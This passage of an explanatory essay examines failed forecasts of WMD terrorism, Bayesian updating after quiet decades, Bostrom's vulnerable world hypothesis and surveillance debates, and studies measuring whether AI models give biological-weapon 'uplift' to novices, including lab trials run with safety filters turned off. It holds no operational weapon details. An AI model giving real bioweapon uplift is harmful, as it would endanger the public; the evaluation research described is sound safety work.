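Other forecasts had clearer outcomes. The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison wrote in a 2004 book that terrorists were more likely than not to explode a nuclear bomb somewhere in the world within a decade. Allison (2018), in *Nuclear Terrorism*, recalls betting colleagues $51 to their $49 that this would happen, and being happy to lose. He then put the chance of such an attack by the end of 2024 at 51% or higher, and that deadline also passed without one.

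Senator Richard Lugar, who had helped create the American programme to secure Soviet weapons, sent a questionnaire to 132 security experts in late 2004 and early 2005 and received 85 replies. In *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, Lugar (2005) reported their estimates for nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks (those using a "dirty bomb" to spread radioactive material). He suggested that the chance of at least one of the four within ten years was as high as 70%.

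In December 2008, a commission set up by Congress and led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent predicted that unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency", terrorists would probably use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. The WMD Commission (2010) repeated this forecast and its condition.

| Forecast | Event | Deadline | Chance given | Did it happen? |
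|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allison, 2004 | Nuclear attack by terrorists | End of 2014 | 51% | No |
| Lugar survey, 2005 | Nuclear attack by anyone | 2015 | Average 29%, median 20% | No |
| Lugar survey, 2005 | Major biological attack by terrorists | 2015 | Average 33%, median 20% | No |
| Lugar survey, 2005 | Major chemical attack by terrorists | 2015 | Average 31%, median 15% | No |
| Lugar survey, 2005 | Dirty bomb affecting much of a city | 2015 | Average 40%, median 40% | No |
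| WMD Commission, 2008 | Terrorist use of a weapon of mass destruction | End of 2013 | Above 50% | Depends on the definition |
| Allison, 2018 | Nuclear attack by terrorists | End of 2024 | 51% or higher | No |

Booker, Baxter and Scouras (*Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, 2024) found that none of the attacks in the Lugar survey had occurred. They evidently did not count insurgents' attacks with crude chemical weapons in Iraq as major.

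The experts disagreed far more than the survey's averages suggest. Four were certain that someone would carry out a nuclear attack within ten years, and one put the chance at zero. No attack occurred, so the four were wrong, but one decade without an attack doesn't show that an estimate of 20% was wrong. Booker and colleagues found that about 13 of the 79 answers to this question fell between 50% and 59%, with only one in each of the ranges on either side. People often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they have no idea, and such answers would have raised the average.

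Booker and colleagues could not tell how Lugar had reached his 70%. Treating the four median estimates as independent gives 67%, but Lugar warned against this calculation because the risks are connected. He also warned that the survey was not a scientific poll. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited the survey, of which only 14 criticised its methods or results.

The same experts also predicted a number of events, which is easier to score than a probability. Their median answer was that four more countries would acquire nuclear weapons within ten years, but only North Korea tested its first one in that time. Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009), by one of the respondents, called the findings "pessimistic" before the first five years were up. This suggests that the group tended to overestimate such dangers. Critics of the survey have argued that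 experts overestimate threats because people who worry about security are more likely to become security experts, and gain influence if others worry too.

The commission's forecast was too vague to score properly. Graham told Congress that it covered nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks, but did not say how many people an attack had to kill (*Statement of Senator Bob Graham*). Henry Sokolski, a member of the commission, said that the forecast relied on a government estimate in which a letter that killed one person could count (Arms Control Association, *WMD Commission Issues Findings*). Mauroni (2014, *Gauging the Risk from Bioterrorism*) judged that the deadline had passed without an attack, but noted that the FBI's definition of such weapons includes explosives. By that definition, the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013 fulfilled the forecast. The Cato Institute complained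 that in more than 100 pages the commission never explained how it had arrived at "more likely than not", beyond saying that it had consulted many experts.

These failures are not independent. Allison answered Lugar's questionnaire and also sat on the commission, according to a press release from Harvard's Belfer Center. A list of failed warnings also leaves out the better ones. Carter and colleagues warned in 1998 that an attack could kill thousands, and three years later one did. But they gave no date or probability, so nobody can score that warning either.

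### What a quiet decade should change

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophic attack at 5% a year, another puts it at 0.1%, and ten years pass without an attack. The chance of such a decade was 60% (0.95¹⁰) if the first forecaster is right and 99% if the second is.

Bayes' rule shows how far this should move someone who had thought the two forecasts equally likely. It multiplies the starting probability of each forecast by the chance that the forecast gave to what actually happened, and divides by the total:

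**chance that the 5% forecast is right = (0.5 × 0.60) ÷ (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 38%**

The forecasters should also revise their own numbers, by an amount that depends on how sure they were. One simple method is to treat a forecast of 5% a year as one attack seen in 20 years. After ten more years without an attack, that becomes one attack in 30 years, or 3.3% a year. A forecast of 0.1% a year is treated as one attack in 1,000 years, which becomes one in 1,010, or about 0.099% a year.

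| Quiet years | A forecast of 5% a year falls to | A forecast of 0.1% a year falls to |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3% | 0.099% |
| 25 | 2.2% | 0.098% |
| 50 | 1.4% | 0.095% |

A decade without an attack lowers the higher forecast, 5% a year, by a third, but lowers the other by only 1%. The first forecaster expected half an attack in that time, so seeing none is informative, while the second expected a hundredth of an attack and has learned almost nothing. A forecaster with more evidence for 5%, equivalent to five attacks in 100 years, should lower it only to 4.5%.

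Booker and colleagues did a similar calculation for the Lugar survey, though only as an illustration. They started with the whole spread of the experts' answers and counted the ten years as a single trial. The average estimate for a nuclear attack fell from 29.2% to 23.2%.

Allison defends his 2004 estimate by comparing it to a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. One tails is very little evidence against those odds, and he thinks it would take a lifetime of quiet decades to show that he was wrong. He has a point, because it would take five quiet decades in a row for the chance of such a run to fall below 5%. But people can prefer a rival forecast much sooner. Suppose a rival had put the chance of an attack at 2% a decade. The two quiet decades to the end of 2024 would be four times as likely under that forecast as under Allison's, so someone who began by thinking the two forecasts equally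 likely to be right should now give Allison's only a 20% chance.

A forecast of 0.1% a year is much harder to refute, because if it were correct, the chance of seeing no attack would stay above 5% for about 3,000 years. If the attack would kill a million people, that forecast still means 1,000 expected deaths a year. But such a low forecast also weakens the case for security spending. Under Mueller and Stewart's method, each dollar of the increase in homeland security spending would return about four cents at that level of risk.

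### Did the warnings prevent the attacks?

Allison's 2004 forecast assumed that governments would stay "on autopilot", as he wrote in an article for the Belfer Center. If governments then did much more, events never tested the forecast. Allison (2009) cites President Kennedy's fear that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Mueller treats this as a typical false alarm, but Allison argues that the warning spurred the efforts that stopped it from coming true.

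Governments did act after 2004. By Allison's count, the number of countries with material suitable for a nuclear weapon fell from 38 in 2009 to 24 in 2016. The United States and its allies also killed or captured most of al-Qaeda's leaders. Successful prevention can make a serious danger look small. In Mueller and Stewart's calculation, old and new security measures together remove 95% of the risk. If an attack that killed a million people had a 2.6% chance each year without security, these measures would reduce that to 0.13%, and there would be a 97% chance of no such attack in 25 years.

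A mistaken warning could be defended in the same way. If prevention explains the absence of attacks, investigators should have found capable groups that were close to success, and attacks should have been more common where governments did little. These forecasts covered the whole world, so prevention had to work even in countries with weak police forces. Mauroni found little sign of serious attempts between 2008 and 2013, only hoaxes and a few failures. He allowed that the campaign against al-Qaeda might have helped, but thought terrorists might never have been very interested in such weapons or able to use them. The laboratories that American forces found in Afghanistan are better evidence for prevention, though they concern only one group.

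Allison himself says that terrorists have mostly lacked organisational skill, a weakness that warnings did little to cause. In 2018 he kept his estimate at 51%, despite the quiet decade and the preventive work he praised, because he thought new dangers had offset that progress. His examples included North Korea's growing arsenal and the collapse of nuclear cooperation between the United States and Russia. He may be right, but he gave no calculation, relied on what "my gut tells me", and admitted that he might have slipped from analysis into advocacy.

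### Is the danger rising?

Another defence of failed warnings is that the danger is growing, so past years without an attack are weak evidence about the future. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack was 0.5% in 2005 and doubled every five years. It would have reached 4% by the early 2020s and 8% in 2025, yet the chance of no attack from 2005 to 2024 would still have been 68%.

The absence of a catastrophe so far neither rules out that the danger is growing nor supports it, so the evidence has to come from changes that should appear before a catastrophe happens. If more people are becoming capable of causing one, there should be more competent attempts and more successful small attacks, unless defences are improving as quickly. Somebody could have checked Rees's claim about how many people would be capable by 2020 without waiting for a disaster, much as researchers now test whether AI models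 help people with little training in biology. Someone who thinks the danger doubles every five years should be willing to say how many serious attempts to expect by 2030, and to lower their estimate of the danger if those attempts do not occur.

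## Bostrom's thought experiment: if mass destruction became easy

Martin Rees thought a world in which millions of people could each cause mass destruction might never come about. Nick Bostrom asked what governments could do if it did. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he concluded that they might have to watch everyone in every country all the time, though he did not recommend that they start.

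### The urn

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. No one has invented such a technology yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and inventions cannot be undone.

Nuclear weapons were a grey ball because they need several kilograms of a material that is very hard to produce. Treaties and export controls have helped keep them out of private hands, but these controls work mainly because the material is so scarce. Bostrom imagines a history in which physics turned out differently and anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

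In this history Leo Szilard, the physicist who first sees the danger, cannot persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why. The government bans nuclear physics, which leaves many unemployed physicists wondering what the secret is. Some work it out, and somebody reveals it, or a scientist abroad makes the same discovery. After several cities are destroyed, governments confiscate glass and batteries, pay informers, raid homes and execute people on the spot for owning banned materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, countries break up into factions that fight civil wars with the bombs until nobody can make more.

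### What Bostrom claims

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom states it more fully as the claim that continued technological development will at some point make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely" unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (now about 1.2 billion people) or a drop in global output of more than half for over a decade. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza together killed less than half of that 15% share.

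Bostrom calls the current state of the world the "semi-anarchic default condition", which has three parts. Governments cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to commit a crime. No institution can reliably make countries cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual", the part of the willing fraction that no punishment would deter.

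Bostrom considers it "an open question" whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilisation is not doomed, because the world could leave the default condition in time. The easy bomb is his example of the danger from small groups. He also describes black balls that would tempt governments into war, reward millions of people for each doing slight damage, or cause a disaster by accident.

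A technology can be a black ball without being very easy to use, if it is destructive enough. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, though a group as rich as Aum Shinrikyo would then be far more dangerous than Aum was. If the same five people could instead kill billions in a single attack, he expects civilisation would last only a few years.

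### Four ways out

Bostrom considers four responses: restricting technology, changing what people want, policing so well that nobody can carry out an attack, and making countries act together.

Stopping technological development altogether would mean ending nearly all inventive activity, which Bostrom thinks would be a catastrophe. He prefers "differential technological development", slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that defences are ready before they are needed. This gives people more time to prepare, but it doesn't solve the problem if attacking remains easier than defending.

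Bostrom estimates that changing people's motives enough to halve the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from an easy weapon by only 5% or 10%. In the four-factor equation, halving the willing fraction halves the expected deaths, because deaths add up attack by attack. Devastation, however, requires some minimum number of willing people, and nobody knows what that number is. It could be one, if a single attack can kill everyone, or a million. If every power of ten in that range is equally likely, halving the residual moves it by about 0.3 of a power of ten, out of six, so the chance of devastation falls by about five percentage points.

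More familiar measures also fail against the easy bomb. If one country keeps the method secret, scientists elsewhere will rediscover it. The materials are everywhere, and people in the residual by definition can't be deterred. This leaves policing, which would have to be almost perfect. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which is more than 8,000 people worldwide. If 8,000 people each tried to destroy a city and the police stopped 99% of them, the rest would still destroy 80 cities.

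The policing would also have to work in every country, so Bostrom thinks a world with this kind of weapon might need global governance too. He compares a state that refused to monitor its citizens, even out of respect for their privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates. By his argument, one superpower that could impose the system on every other country would be enough.

### The high-tech panopticon

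Bostrom illustrates such policing with a system he calls the high-tech panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. Software analyzes the recordings as they arrive and forwards anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send the police. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide people's identities until an investigation needs them. Other people and programs monitor the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names deliberately, to remind readers of the other ways such a system could be used.

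He writes that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the whole world could have this for less than 1% of its GDP. The total would be about $1.1 trillion a year, which in 2019 was slightly more than 1% of world output at market exchange rates and less than 1% after adjusting for price differences between countries. He thinks the savings on ordinary crime might cover it.

The system's monetary cost is easy to justify under Mueller and Stewart's break-even method. At $6.5 million a life, an event that kills 15% of humanity costs an average of $975,000 for every person alive. At $140 per person a year, the system would take about 7,000 years to cost that much, so it would be worth its price if it prevented one such event in that time. The number of false alarms would also be manageable. If the software wrongly flagged each person once every ten years, officers would receive 2.2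 million false alerts a day. At half an hour each, that is a day's work for about 140,000 officers. But each false alert would let a stranger look into somebody's private life, and these calculations don't put a monetary value on that loss of privacy.

Bostrom himself warns that despots could use the surveillance system to make rebellion impossible, and that an intolerant majority could use it to suppress unusual ways of living. He also warns that people who know they are being recorded may become guarded and bland, and that if a bad ideology captured a world government, there might be no rival left to show that a better way existed. He predicts that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

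The system would also take years to build, while a black ball might give only hours or days of warning. Governments might therefore have to build it in advance and leave it mostly switched off, which Bostrom admits would create "turnkey totalitarianism". He replies that starting carefully in calm times might prevent a worse project from being started in a panic. He does not judge whether the benefits would outweigh the dangers.

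### How long would such a world last?

In Sotos's model, each capable person has the same small chance of ending civilisation each year. The danger would become urgent long before the median survival time, because the chance of disaster reaches 1% after about a seventieth of that time and 5% after about a thirteenth. The table assumes a yearly chance of one in ten million per capable person.

| People able to end civilisation | Time until the chance reaches 1% | 5% | 50% |
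|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 years | 510 years | 6,900 years |
| 10,000 | 10 years | 51 years | 690 years |
| 1,000,000 | 5 weeks | 6 months | 7 years |

Sotos puts the number of capable people today at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. He suggests that governments plan around the times in the 1% or 5% column instead of the median, and compare them with how long a defence would take to develop. With a million capable people, keeping the total chance of catastrophe below 1% over ten years would require each person's yearly chance of causing one to be under one in a billion, which he calls "perhaps an impossibility, given human nature". In the model, surveillance that stopped 99% of attempts would move the world from the bottom row of the table to the middle one.

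Sotos also states that if the yearly chance is uncertain, civilisation's prospects are worse than his figures suggest. He is right if the chance of acting varies from person to person, because one person who is certain to act ends civilisation at once, however peaceful the rest are. But this is wrong if everyone shares the same rate and the uncertainty is about what that rate is. Suppose the total yearly chance of disaster is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. At the average of about 0.5%, civilisation would have a 0.6% chance of lasting a thousand years. Its actual chance is about 45%, because it would probably survive if the lower rate is correct.

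### Is there a right not to be watched?

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu reached a similar position through ethics. *Unfit for the future* (Savulescu and Persson, 2012), an essay drawn from their book of that name, argues that it has always been easier to harm people than to help them, and that technology has made the harm far greater while human morality is still suited to groups of about 150. According to *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* by the philosopher John Harris, a frequent critic of theirs, they fear, like Joy and Rees, that small groups will become able to harm millions and that a few people will want to. Harris thinks they are pessimistic "to the point of paranoia".

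Their main remedy is research into drugs and other biological ways of making people more moral. They admit that this research has barely begun, and that the people in charge of it would be as flawed as everyone else. According to Kaj Sotala's *Book review*, their book also argues that people should be ready to give up their privacy to stop terrorists with weapons of mass destruction.

Persson and Savulescu, in *The Irrelevance of a Moral Right to Privacy for Biomedical Moral Enhancement*, deny that anyone has a moral right to privacy, meaning a right that others not learn true things about you. In their view, others can wrong you by how they obtain the information or what they do with it, but not simply by having it. They use the example of an all-knowing and morally perfect God, who would know everyone's secrets without wronging anybody. They still accept legal rights to privacy that serve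 the common good. A law against stalking, for instance, makes sense because someone who follows a stranger for weeks probably means harm.

The philosopher Peter Königs accepts much of this but draws a less comfortable conclusion in *Government Surveillance, Privacy, and Legitimacy* (2022). He imagines a state in which no official ever looks at the data improperly and no future government could misuse it. He finds nothing wrong with surveillance there, but no real state is like that, which also makes Persson and Savulescu's example of God a poor guide to governments. Established democracies can decay, and their successors would inherit the cameras. Even a healthy democracy has some laws with excessive punishments, which surveillance would help it enforce.

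Sotala objects that privacy lets people do harmless things that others would punish them for. If everyone could see everyone, people would behave more cautiously, and behaviour that used to seem normal would then look suspicious. He thinks the resulting unhappiness might outweigh the suffering from several nuclear terrorist attacks. Even if he is right, this doesn't answer the case of the easy bomb, where there could be thousands of attacks without surveillance.

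### Is destruction getting easier?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive over time. In Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see any data series that shows this. He cites the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that one person working alone can't kill more people today than 2,000 years ago, and the researcher Anders Sandberg, who looked for a strong trend and did not find one. Clauset and his colleagues found that the typical terrorist attack had not become deadlier, which is consistent with Hanson's view.

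These findings are good evidence against a steady rise, but weaker evidence against a black ball, because it would come out of the urn in a single draw. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) recalls that Admiral William Leahy, an experienced weapons officer who had taught physics and chemistry, was certain the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet where the air smothers ordinary fires and the sand is a metal that burns fiercely once hot enough. Its inhabitants might never have seen a fire, and would find the idea absurd until somebody understood the chemistry. After that, anyone who understood it could burn the planet's surface.

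This reply makes the hypothesis very hard to test. Nielsen admits this, since the hypothesis is a claim about every technology that anyone might ever invent. He calls its rough opposite the Friendly World Hypothesis, and thinks most people who work on technology assume it without argument. A cheap invention that destroyed civilisation would refute the Friendly World Hypothesis, but nobody would be left to learn from the result. He suspects that people's opinions depend largely on what their training has led them to expect.

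Hanson's broader objection is that, as lawyers say, bad cases make bad law. For every extreme story in which the world needs more government, somebody can tell an equally extreme one in which it needs less. Bostrom says "almost nothing" about the drawbacks of surveillance and world government because he considers them well known. Hanson thinks that anyone looking for new benefits of strong government should look just as hard for new dangers. His objection is fair, particularly because Bostrom says the case for surveillance is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, but never gives that probability. Without one, the argument can slide into fanaticism.

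### People, defences and bottlenecks

Bostrom's figure of more than one person in a million is also a guess. He bases it on the variety of human motives, such as hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity. He notes that people already carry out damaging cyberattacks for similar reasons, but concedes that far fewer would use a nuclear weapon.

Bostrom's thought experiment does not require his figure for the share of people willing to attack to be exactly right. If each attack killed a million people, it would take 1,200 attacks to reach his threshold of 15% of humanity, and one willing person in every seven million would be enough to carry them out. If only one person in a billion were willing, there would be eight attacks and eight million deaths, far short of the threshold. Existing evidence is not enough to tell which rate is closer to the truth. The record of American biology graduates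 suggests an upper limit of about one in a million per year for a deadly biological attack, and both rates are below that limit.

The number of people who want to destroy civilisation may also change. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply to Bostrom in the journal *Global Policy*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković complains that Bostrom pays little attention to what motivates such people. He thinks totalitarian governments and ideologies are an important cause, and that reducing their influence would shrink this residual. His main example comes from a novel by Liu Cixin, in which a Chinese scientist who saw Red Guards beat her father to death later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković also cites scholars who describe a fascination with death under totalitarian regimes, but he gives no figures on how many people these regimes turn into would-be mass killers.

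It is harder to judge whether defence will also get cheaper. Nielsen points out that a technology's danger depends on what surrounds it. Fire is much less of a threat in a city with fire engines, building rules and fire-resistant materials. He also notes that the market supplies too little protection, because much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. Sotos thinks each attack may need its own defence. In his example, there are a million possible attacks and each takes a year to counter, so the danger could last a million years. But this assumes that every defence works against only one attack. Early warning and spare hospital capacity help against many kinds of attack and in natural disasters, so governments have reason to pay for them even if they doubt Bostrom's hypothesis.

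The easy bomb is also a special case because Bostrom deliberately made its ingredients common. Most real technologies have bottlenecks, such as a rare material, an expensive machine or an uncommon skill. Bostrom agrees that for several years only people in certain laboratories might be able to misuse a new technology, and that screening them would help. He recommends starting with such partial measures, including background checks, better tracking of equipment and protection for whistleblowers. He warns that attackers could look for a country with laxer rules, and that the bottleneck might not last. Even so, checking a few thousand specialists is far less intrusive than putting a camera on eight billion people, and the case for the panopticon depends on there being no bottleneck where access could be controlled.

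Ćirković wants researchers to look for bottlenecks in advance by mapping which technologies lead to which others, so that society can find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He compares this to the knowledge of a car mechanic, who does not know the specification of every part but knows which ones tend to fail and how they affect the rest. But a good map would also help anyone who wanted a black ball. Bostrom notes that risk assessment can increase a risk by producing dangerous information, so the most useful parts of the map might have to stay secret.

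### The danger from surveillance itself

Ćirković also worries about a vicious circle in which creeping surveillance radicalises people, and governments respond with more surveillance. A system that stops 90% of attempts still reduces successful attacks unless it makes the residual more than ten times as large, but one that stops only 30% increases them if the residual grows by more than 43%. The circle is therefore most dangerous while surveillance is incomplete and only partly effective, as it would probably be for many years before governments had anything like a panopticon.

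Even a working panopticon would be vulnerable to the people who run it, and someone who wanted to do enormous harm would have a strong reason to become one of them. Governments that trusted the system might also neglect other defences, and suffer more if it failed.

Tyranny is a larger danger still. If universal surveillance cut the chance of devastation from 0.1% a year to 0.01%, the chance over a century would fall from 9.5% to 1%. But if the system also had a 0.1% yearly chance of becoming a lasting worldwide tyranny, and that would be as bad as devastation, the world would be slightly worse off with the system than without it. Probably no one could make a system that safe from capture in every country at once, or prove that they had. If the chance of devastation were 10% a year, as it might be if bombs were easy to make, surveillance would clearly be worth the risk. Ćirković defends Bostrom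 on these grounds, saying that Bostrom's measures become more drastic only as the threat grows. But governments would have to start building the system before they knew how high the chance of devastation was.

### Searches that reveal only what is sought

All of this assumes that more security means less privacy. In a talk, Ben Garfinkel (2018) argued that people spend too much time debating how much of one to give up for the other, and too little looking for ways to weaken the trade-off. A police officer who suspects that a bag contains a bomb can open the bag and see everything inside, or leave it shut and learn nothing. A sniffer dog gives the officer a third choice. If the dog is accurate, the officer learns only whether there is a bomb, and the owner can hear for herself whether the dog barked.

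Cryptographers have built something similar for data. Suppose the same person robs three banks, and the police want to know whose phone was near all three. Traditionally they would collect tens of thousands of records from nearby phone masts and compare them. Garfinkel describes a method published in 2014 that gives them only the names that appear on all three lists. One way to do this is for three separate record-holders to each scramble every phone number on every list with their own secret keys. The order of scrambling doesn't affect the result, so a number on all three lists looks the same on each. The record-holders then unscramble only the matches.

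Another technique, the zero-knowledge proof, lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. Garfinkel cites 2016 work that would let an agency prove it had followed an approved rule while keeping the rule secret, since criminals might use it to avoid detection. Such a proof could have helped with the NSA's telephone records, where a court had relied on the government's word that its software blocked unapproved searches.

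In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) defend an extreme form of prevention. They imagine a "God Machine", a computer that predicts people's decisions and prevents only decisions to commit atrocious acts. They argue that it would leave people with extensive freedom, and that protecting victims justifies restricting freedom in this way.

These searches work only if someone can describe in advance what to look for. A dog can be trained because its trainers know what explosives smell like, and the police in the bank example already know about three robberies. The first attack with a new technology may have no known pattern. In Bostrom's thought experiment, a search for people with glass, metal and batteries would match nearly everyone. The search must also make very few mistakes, because so few people are planning an attack. A court or legislature would still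 have to examine the search rule, because proof that an agency followed it does not show that the rule was fair or effective.

Nielsen asks whether anyone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect and stop catastrophic acts while guaranteeing freedoms at least as good as today's. By "provable" he means very strong guarantees, using mathematics where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere. He thinks Bostrom's panopticon is an extreme remedy that may do more harm than good, but that something better may be possible. Most existing surveillance has little outside oversight and no real competition, and the agencies that run it seldom share the work with organizations that have different motives. As a result, many obvious safeguards haven't been tried. He notes that Apple knows more about him than East Germany's secret police knew about most citizens, yet such companies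 have abused their knowledge much less than he would have predicted in 2000. The comparison is only partly reassuring because, as he says, Apple has no power of life and death over him.

Nielsen does not offer a design, and the hardest part would be making the guarantee outlast the government that gave it. Cryptography can show that an approved program is running today, but it can't stop a new government from ordering a different one. Bostrom suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must agree before the system can operate, and each official sees only what the job requires. That would slow a would-be dictator for as long as the parties stayed independent. Police forces could try this first on searches they already do with a warrant, where a judge could check whether the private method finds the same suspects as the old one.

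## AI models and biological weapons: has the number of capable people grown?

AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude can answer questions that used to require a trained biologist. The companies that make them worry that this could let more people build biological weapons. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more a person can do with a tool than without it.

In the four-factor equation, uplift could raise expected deaths by making more people capable of an attack or by raising the chance of success for people who are already capable. Suppose 1,000 experts are capable today. If AI doubles their chance of success, expected deaths double. If it instead makes one in 1,000 of the world's ten million science graduates (an invented number) capable, it adds 10,000 people and the capable population grows elevenfold. Help that fails nearly everyone who uses it could therefore still greatly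 increase expected deaths, unless the newcomers are much less willing to attack than the experts or much less likely to succeed.

### Written tests

In an early RAND trial using models from the summer of 2023, some teams planned a biological attack with only the internet, while others also had a model. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in how workable they were, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026). (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Models have improved so much since then that this result is now mostly of historical interest. METR (2026), a group that tests AI models, notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

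A model can score well on its own without making its user competent. To measure how much AI helps novices, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave eight sets of difficult biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Some could use leading models of mid-2025, while others had only the internet. Those with AI were about four times as accurate, with a plausible range from 2.6 to 6.9 times. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets that experts had answered. This may be partly because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time.

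The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. That gap may close as people become more used to AI, even if the models stop improving.

Amazon's study, described by Gupta and colleagues, was much larger, and its participants wrote complete plans instead of answering questions. The 527 participants knew some basic science but had no expertise, and 139 of them wrote plans involving biological weapons. Some participants used an unreleased Amazon model, some used only the internet, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts graded each plan several times without knowing which plans had involved AI.

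Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift for biological weapons. The model did provide material uplift for one of the three other types of weapon, so Amazon retrained it and added filters until it no longer did. Uplift counted as material only if scores rose by at least a tenth of the scale, and by more than chance would explain, both for people who planned with the model from the start and for those who used it to revise their plans.

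Both studies could be right, since they tested different models and a plan is harder than a question because one bad step can ruin it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns against comparing uplift figures from written tests with those from laboratories. It recommends measuring separately how well people find information, plan an experiment, carry it out and recover when it fails.

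### Trials in a laboratory

A written test doesn't measure tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that Aum Shinrikyo's biologists lacked. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them a fully equipped laboratory and five tasks modelled on work with viruses. Half, chosen at random, could use the best models from three companies with the safety filters turned off, while the other half had only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

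Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). On this main measure, AI made no significant difference. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI became somewhat less confident in it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

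Other results were more favourable to AI. The group with AI had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks and finished one of them about six days sooner on average. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6, and a value below 1 would mean that AI made people less likely to succeed.

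The trial was also too small for its main result to be very informative. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of people to succeed without AI and 40% with it. Because so few succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. It would find no significant effect 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds, and about 95% of the time if AI did nothing. Someone who had thought these two possibilities equally likely should therefore still give the doubling a probability of about 40% after the trial found no significant effect.

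A trial of this size would also probably miss rare successes. If AI enabled one novice in 1,000 to do the whole job, a group of 77 would have only about a 7% chance of including such a person. Yet in the invented example, that rate was enough to increase the capable population elevenfold.

On the other hand, the trial was easier than a real project because participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one process. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect, and recommends running a new one every six months.

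### Whose mistakes held people back?

Many people took the trial as confirmation that hands-on skill is the main barrier. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this by reading the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. They focused on a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer, where a model should have helped most.

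The original analysis suggested that 56 of the 60 people with AI who got as far as requesting materials had made the right choices. The notebooks showed that only 29 then used an approach that could have worked, and that the models had often given people wrong advice. Twelve people completed the task, which is 21% of 56 but 41% of 29, so the practical part may have been much easier than it had seemed. If all 60 had planned correctly and succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have completed the task, twice as many as did.

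This is probably too optimistic, since the people who planned correctly may also have been better with their hands. It also concerns only one task, and completing the whole sequence was much harder. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make the same mistakes and answer badly worded questions better. The 2025 null result is therefore a poor guide to current models, though finding out how much more they help would take another trial.

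The skill barrier may also be lower than many people assume. Hong and colleagues expected one of the tasks to be difficult without a teacher, but more than half of the participants managed it with only the internet. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that security specialists rely too heavily on lack of laboratory experience to keep people safe. Their organisation, SecureBio, works to reduce biological risks and took part in the reanalysis, so the two arguments are not entirely independent.

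Testing trained people may be more informative than testing novices. According to the 2026 review, lone attackers would probably gain mainly information and advice, while an organised group could divide the work and turn the same advice into results. Trained people also know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer. Anthropic's trial for its Mythos Preview model gave 33 doctoral-level biologists a written planning exercise. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 and those with only the internet scored 0.37, though none of the plans was fully workable. OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* describes how GPT-5 improved a routine laboratory procedure over several rounds of real experiments. That was legitimate research, but it suggests that AI could make capable people more likely to succeed before it makes many novices capable.

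### What developers assume

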